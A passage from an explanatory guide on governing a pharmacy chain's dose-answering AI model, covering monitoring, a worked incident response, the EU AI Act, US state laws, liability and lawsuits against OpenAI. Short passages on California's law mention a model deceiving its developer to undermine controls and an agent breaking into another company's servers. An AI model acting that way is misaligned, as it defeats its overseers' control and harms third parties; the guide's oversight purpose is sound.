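| New users or uses | Care-home staff ask about residents who each take ten medicines | A monthly review of the kinds of question |
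| Incident | A parent reports a wrong dose, or another chain's assistant gives one | Complaints, the supplier's notices and incident databases |
| Monitored rate above the pass mark | More than 1 in 1,000 of the model's answers about children's doses are dangerous | Monitoring of live questions |
| New research | Researchers publish a way past filters like the chain's | A named person who checks security and medical journals every month |

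New users are the easiest of these to miss, because every version number stays the same.

A change should reopen only the register entries whose evidence it affects. For example, correcting a branch's opening hours doesn't require repeating 7,800 dose questions. But someone other than the engineer who wants the change should decide whether it is minor.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose engineers edit the instructions 12 times, and each edit lowers the share of complete answers by 0.3 percentage points. A test against the previous version would probably miss each drop, but together the drops would lower the score from 97% to 93.4%. The chain should therefore compare every new version with the one Baird approved.

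### What to monitor after release

The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six categories. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, which brought together about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The right-hand column applies the six categories to the pharmacy.

| Category | Question | What the pharmacy could monitor |
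|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of answers that state too high a dose |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Outages, and waiting times for a pharmacist |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | What dose parents gave after reading the answer |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Attempts to look up other people's purchases |
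| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether every customer sees that they are talking to an AI |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Whether customers stop asking pharmacists about things the assistant handles badly |

People at the workshops complained of a lack of trusted standards. They were often unsure what to measure, or what to do when monitoring found something odd. Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the published papers, and Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Each incident database uses its own criteria, and one participant thought that incident monitoring depended heavily on news coverage. The chain therefore can't treat a lack of reported incidents as evidence that similar products are safe.

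Rao and colleagues collected these problems but did not test solutions, so the chain has to choose its own measures. It should start with the assumptions its approval depends on most.

Monitoring creates a privacy risk because chat logs can reveal customers' illnesses. For dose questions, the chain could keep the child's age and weight, the product, the question with names removed, and the answer. It could delete the rest after a week.

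### How live results correct the estimate

The chain's filter sends about 95% of questions about children's doses to a pharmacist. The model can also answer those questions without customers seeing the answers, and an ordinary program can compare the dose in each answer with the leaflet. At full release, this would give the chain about 8,550 such answers every three months.

Suppose 17 of them exceed the leaflet's maximum. That is about 2 in 1,000, twice the model's limit and up from about 0.26 in 1,000 in the January test. If the true rate were at the limit, the probability of seeing 17 or more would be under 1%, so the chain shouldn't attribute the excess to chance.

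At this rate, the model would write about 72 dangerous answers to the 36,000 questions it receives in a year. If the filter stops 95% of them, 3.6 would reach parents, which is above the limit of two. If it stops only half, 36 would reach parents.

Complaints might not have revealed the problem. The filter lets through about 450 of these questions in three months. If 2 in 1,000 get a dangerous answer, there is a 41% chance that no parent receives one in that time.

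When pharmacists read the 17 questions, they find that in 14 of them the parent gave the child's weight in stones and pounds. The hospital pharmacist had warned in her dissent that the chain didn't yet know how parents phrase their questions. The chain then takes four steps:

1. Contain: the pharmacist on duty stops the assistant from giving children's doses and has it show a phone number instead. Rolling back to the previous version wouldn't help, because that version probably has the same fault. It would be the right response if the failures had begun with an update.
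2. Update the register: Ruth Adeyemi changes the residual risk to between 3.6 and 36 dangerous answers a year, links the 17 failures, and moves the risk from "accepted" back to "open".
3. Retest: engineers fix the weight conversion, and the tester writes 7,800 new questions in the kind of language parents used. The original pass mark still applies.
4. Decide again: Baird signs a new record that explains why the January estimate was too low.

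If a dangerous answer has already reached a parent, someone should contact the family as soon as the assistant has stopped giving doses. The containment measure also needs an end date, or it could become permanent without anyone having approved it.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to meet those duties or demonstrate compliance in another way. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, including by requesting information or recalling a model.

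Under the code, a developer defines measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case tests understate the model's abilities or people get around its safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

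The developer still decides what "acceptable" means, although it has to justify its criteria. But for four named risks, including harmful manipulation, the code doesn't let the developer replace the tiers with looser criteria. OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this rule unless the fuller, unpublished version contains them.

Before placing a model on the EU market, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. The report describes the model, its expected uses and its test results, justifies accepting the risk, and explains how the developer decided to go ahead. It also lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These are reasons to reopen the approval, written down before anyone has an interest in ignoring them. The pharmacy should add a similar list to its own decision record.

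The code also calls for developers to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the process works. OpenAI makes its Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the code, and a US company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's law. A regulator can tell from this which company to contact, but not which person accepted a particular risk.

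CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a developer has to go through the code's risk process before a significant update as well as a new release. OpenAI will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses or connections that increase the risk, and a serious incident.

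OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary in any of three cases:

- The model's abilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code's rules for comparing models.

The second exception saves work when a model is about to become obsolete, but customers may keep using the old model long after its successor arrives. The successor may also not be released as planned. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its expected release. A developer that skips a review under this exception should carry it out as soon as the successor is delayed.

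The six-monthly review is weaker than the expiry date on Baird's approval, because the model stays available if OpenAI's staff miss a review.

The code sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office after a serious incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It also limits how long a developer can block outside evaluators from publishing their findings, normally to 30 business days.

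### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The AI Act also regulates systems according to their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of high-risk uses, including sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. For these systems, the provider (usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must:

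- manage risks throughout the system's life
- use suitable data for training and testing
- keep technical documentation and automatic logs
- give deployers clear instructions
- design the system so that people can oversee it
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- show before release that the system meets these requirements, then monitor it and report serious incidents.

Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. An organisation that keeps a good risk register will already have much of the evidence that it meets these requirements.

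The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The main dates below come from the amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and from a European Parliament timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, such as on social scoring |
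| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output as artificial |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

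The December 2026 ban can apply even if a provider never intended its system to make such images, provided that people can foreseeably and repeatedly make them with it and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Companies should get legal advice before they test image generators, because the exception for red teaming with child sexual abuse material depends on national law.

Companies will be presumed to comply with the high-risk rules if they follow the EU's official standards. By October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, was available. Following the code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't give companies the same presumption.

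The pharmacy's assistant probably isn't on the list of high-risk uses. But software that works out a dose for an individual patient may count as a medical device, so if the chain operates in the EU, it needs a lawyer's written opinion before the assistant offers children's doses.

A later change can also alter the chain's legal position. If the chain starts using the assistant to sort job applications, it may become the provider of a high-risk system. According to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers have good reason to put this restriction in every contract, so the chain should check for it before planning a new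 use.

If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. Exempting existing systems spares companies from redoing old work, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the rules apply and then avoid redesigns, including ones that would make the system safer.

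### Three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. The New York and Illinois columns draw on a November 2026 report by The Paypers, a financial news site, and a July 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
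| What they publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new frontier model | A safety framework | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Check the act |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Check the act |
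| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws covers the pharmacy chain, which doesn't train frontier models. It still has duties under medicines, consumer and data protection law. If the assistant reveals to a stranger that a customer takes HIV medicine, for example, European data protection law generally gives the chain 72 hours to notify the regulator.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A developer's loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, or if it leads to a catastrophe on the scale set out in the law. Deception by the model can count only if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone may therefore fall outside the definition.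 A developer that reopens approvals only after a legally reportable incident will miss many of the warnings it needs.

SB 53 also lets the state penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and that OpenAI denied it. Penalising companies for not following their own frameworks makes specific promises riskier for them than vague ones, so regulators also need to look at what a framework leaves out.

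The fines are small for the largest developers. At an annualised revenue of $40 billion, OpenAI takes in $1 million roughly every 13 minutes. Illinois's audits may have more effect, because they could uncover a problem before it hurts anyone.

### Who is liable when an approved system causes harm

Baird's signature makes him accountable inside the chain, but it doesn't usually transfer the chain's legal liability to him. If a child is hurt, the parents will most likely sue the chain, which offered the assistant, and perhaps the supplier as well.

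A deployer can't excuse a mistake by blaming the chatbot. In the Air Canada case, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed. The supplier may also be liable if its model was defective or it hid a known fault. The deployer and supplier can agree by contract how to share the cost, but the contract generally can't stop an injured customer from suing either of them.

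How much a good approval record helps depends on the type of claim. In a negligence case, the court considers whether the company took reasonable care, so test results, a reasoned decision and a quick response to warnings are useful evidence. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

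The person who signed is most likely to be held personally liable if they knowingly approved false evidence, hid a danger or took a direct part in unlawful conduct. A registered pharmacist or doctor could also lose their licence. An honest mistake is much less likely to lead to a claim against the signer personally, partly because employers are normally responsible for what their staff do at work. The rules differ between countries, so approvers should ask before signing whether the company's insurance covers them.

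### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. As of early December, the allegations were untested in court.

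Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta's office considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. Any company with a thorough risk register will have a written record of many harms it foresaw, so what it did about each one will matter a great deal.

Other lawsuits concern harm to people who used ChatGPT. In 2025 a family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their teenage son to suicide. OpenAI denied liability in a court filing that November. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta called himself "encouraged" that September by the company's response to concerns about children. His later suit shows that a good meeting with a regulator provides little protection against legal action.

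Florida went further in June 2026 by suing Sam Altman personally as well as the company. Fortune (2026) reports that the state accuses them of ignoring internal and external safety warnings and releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. The Florida Attorney General's complaint also names the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and relies partly on a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The claims against Altman concern his own alleged conduct, so they don't imply that anyone who signs an approval is personally liable. Both ChatGPT cases rest on allegations, and anyone citing them should check the court records for later rulings or settlements.

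Florida's claim about ignored warnings could lead companies to stop recording dissent. If a child were hurt, the parents' lawyer would certainly ask for the hospital pharmacist's objection to children's doses. But the pharmacist could testify about her objection even if the chain had not recorded it, and without a record Baird would have no dated reply to show that he had considered it and ordered daily checks. The record would hurt the chain most if pharmacists had stopped those checks and nobody had reopened the approval.
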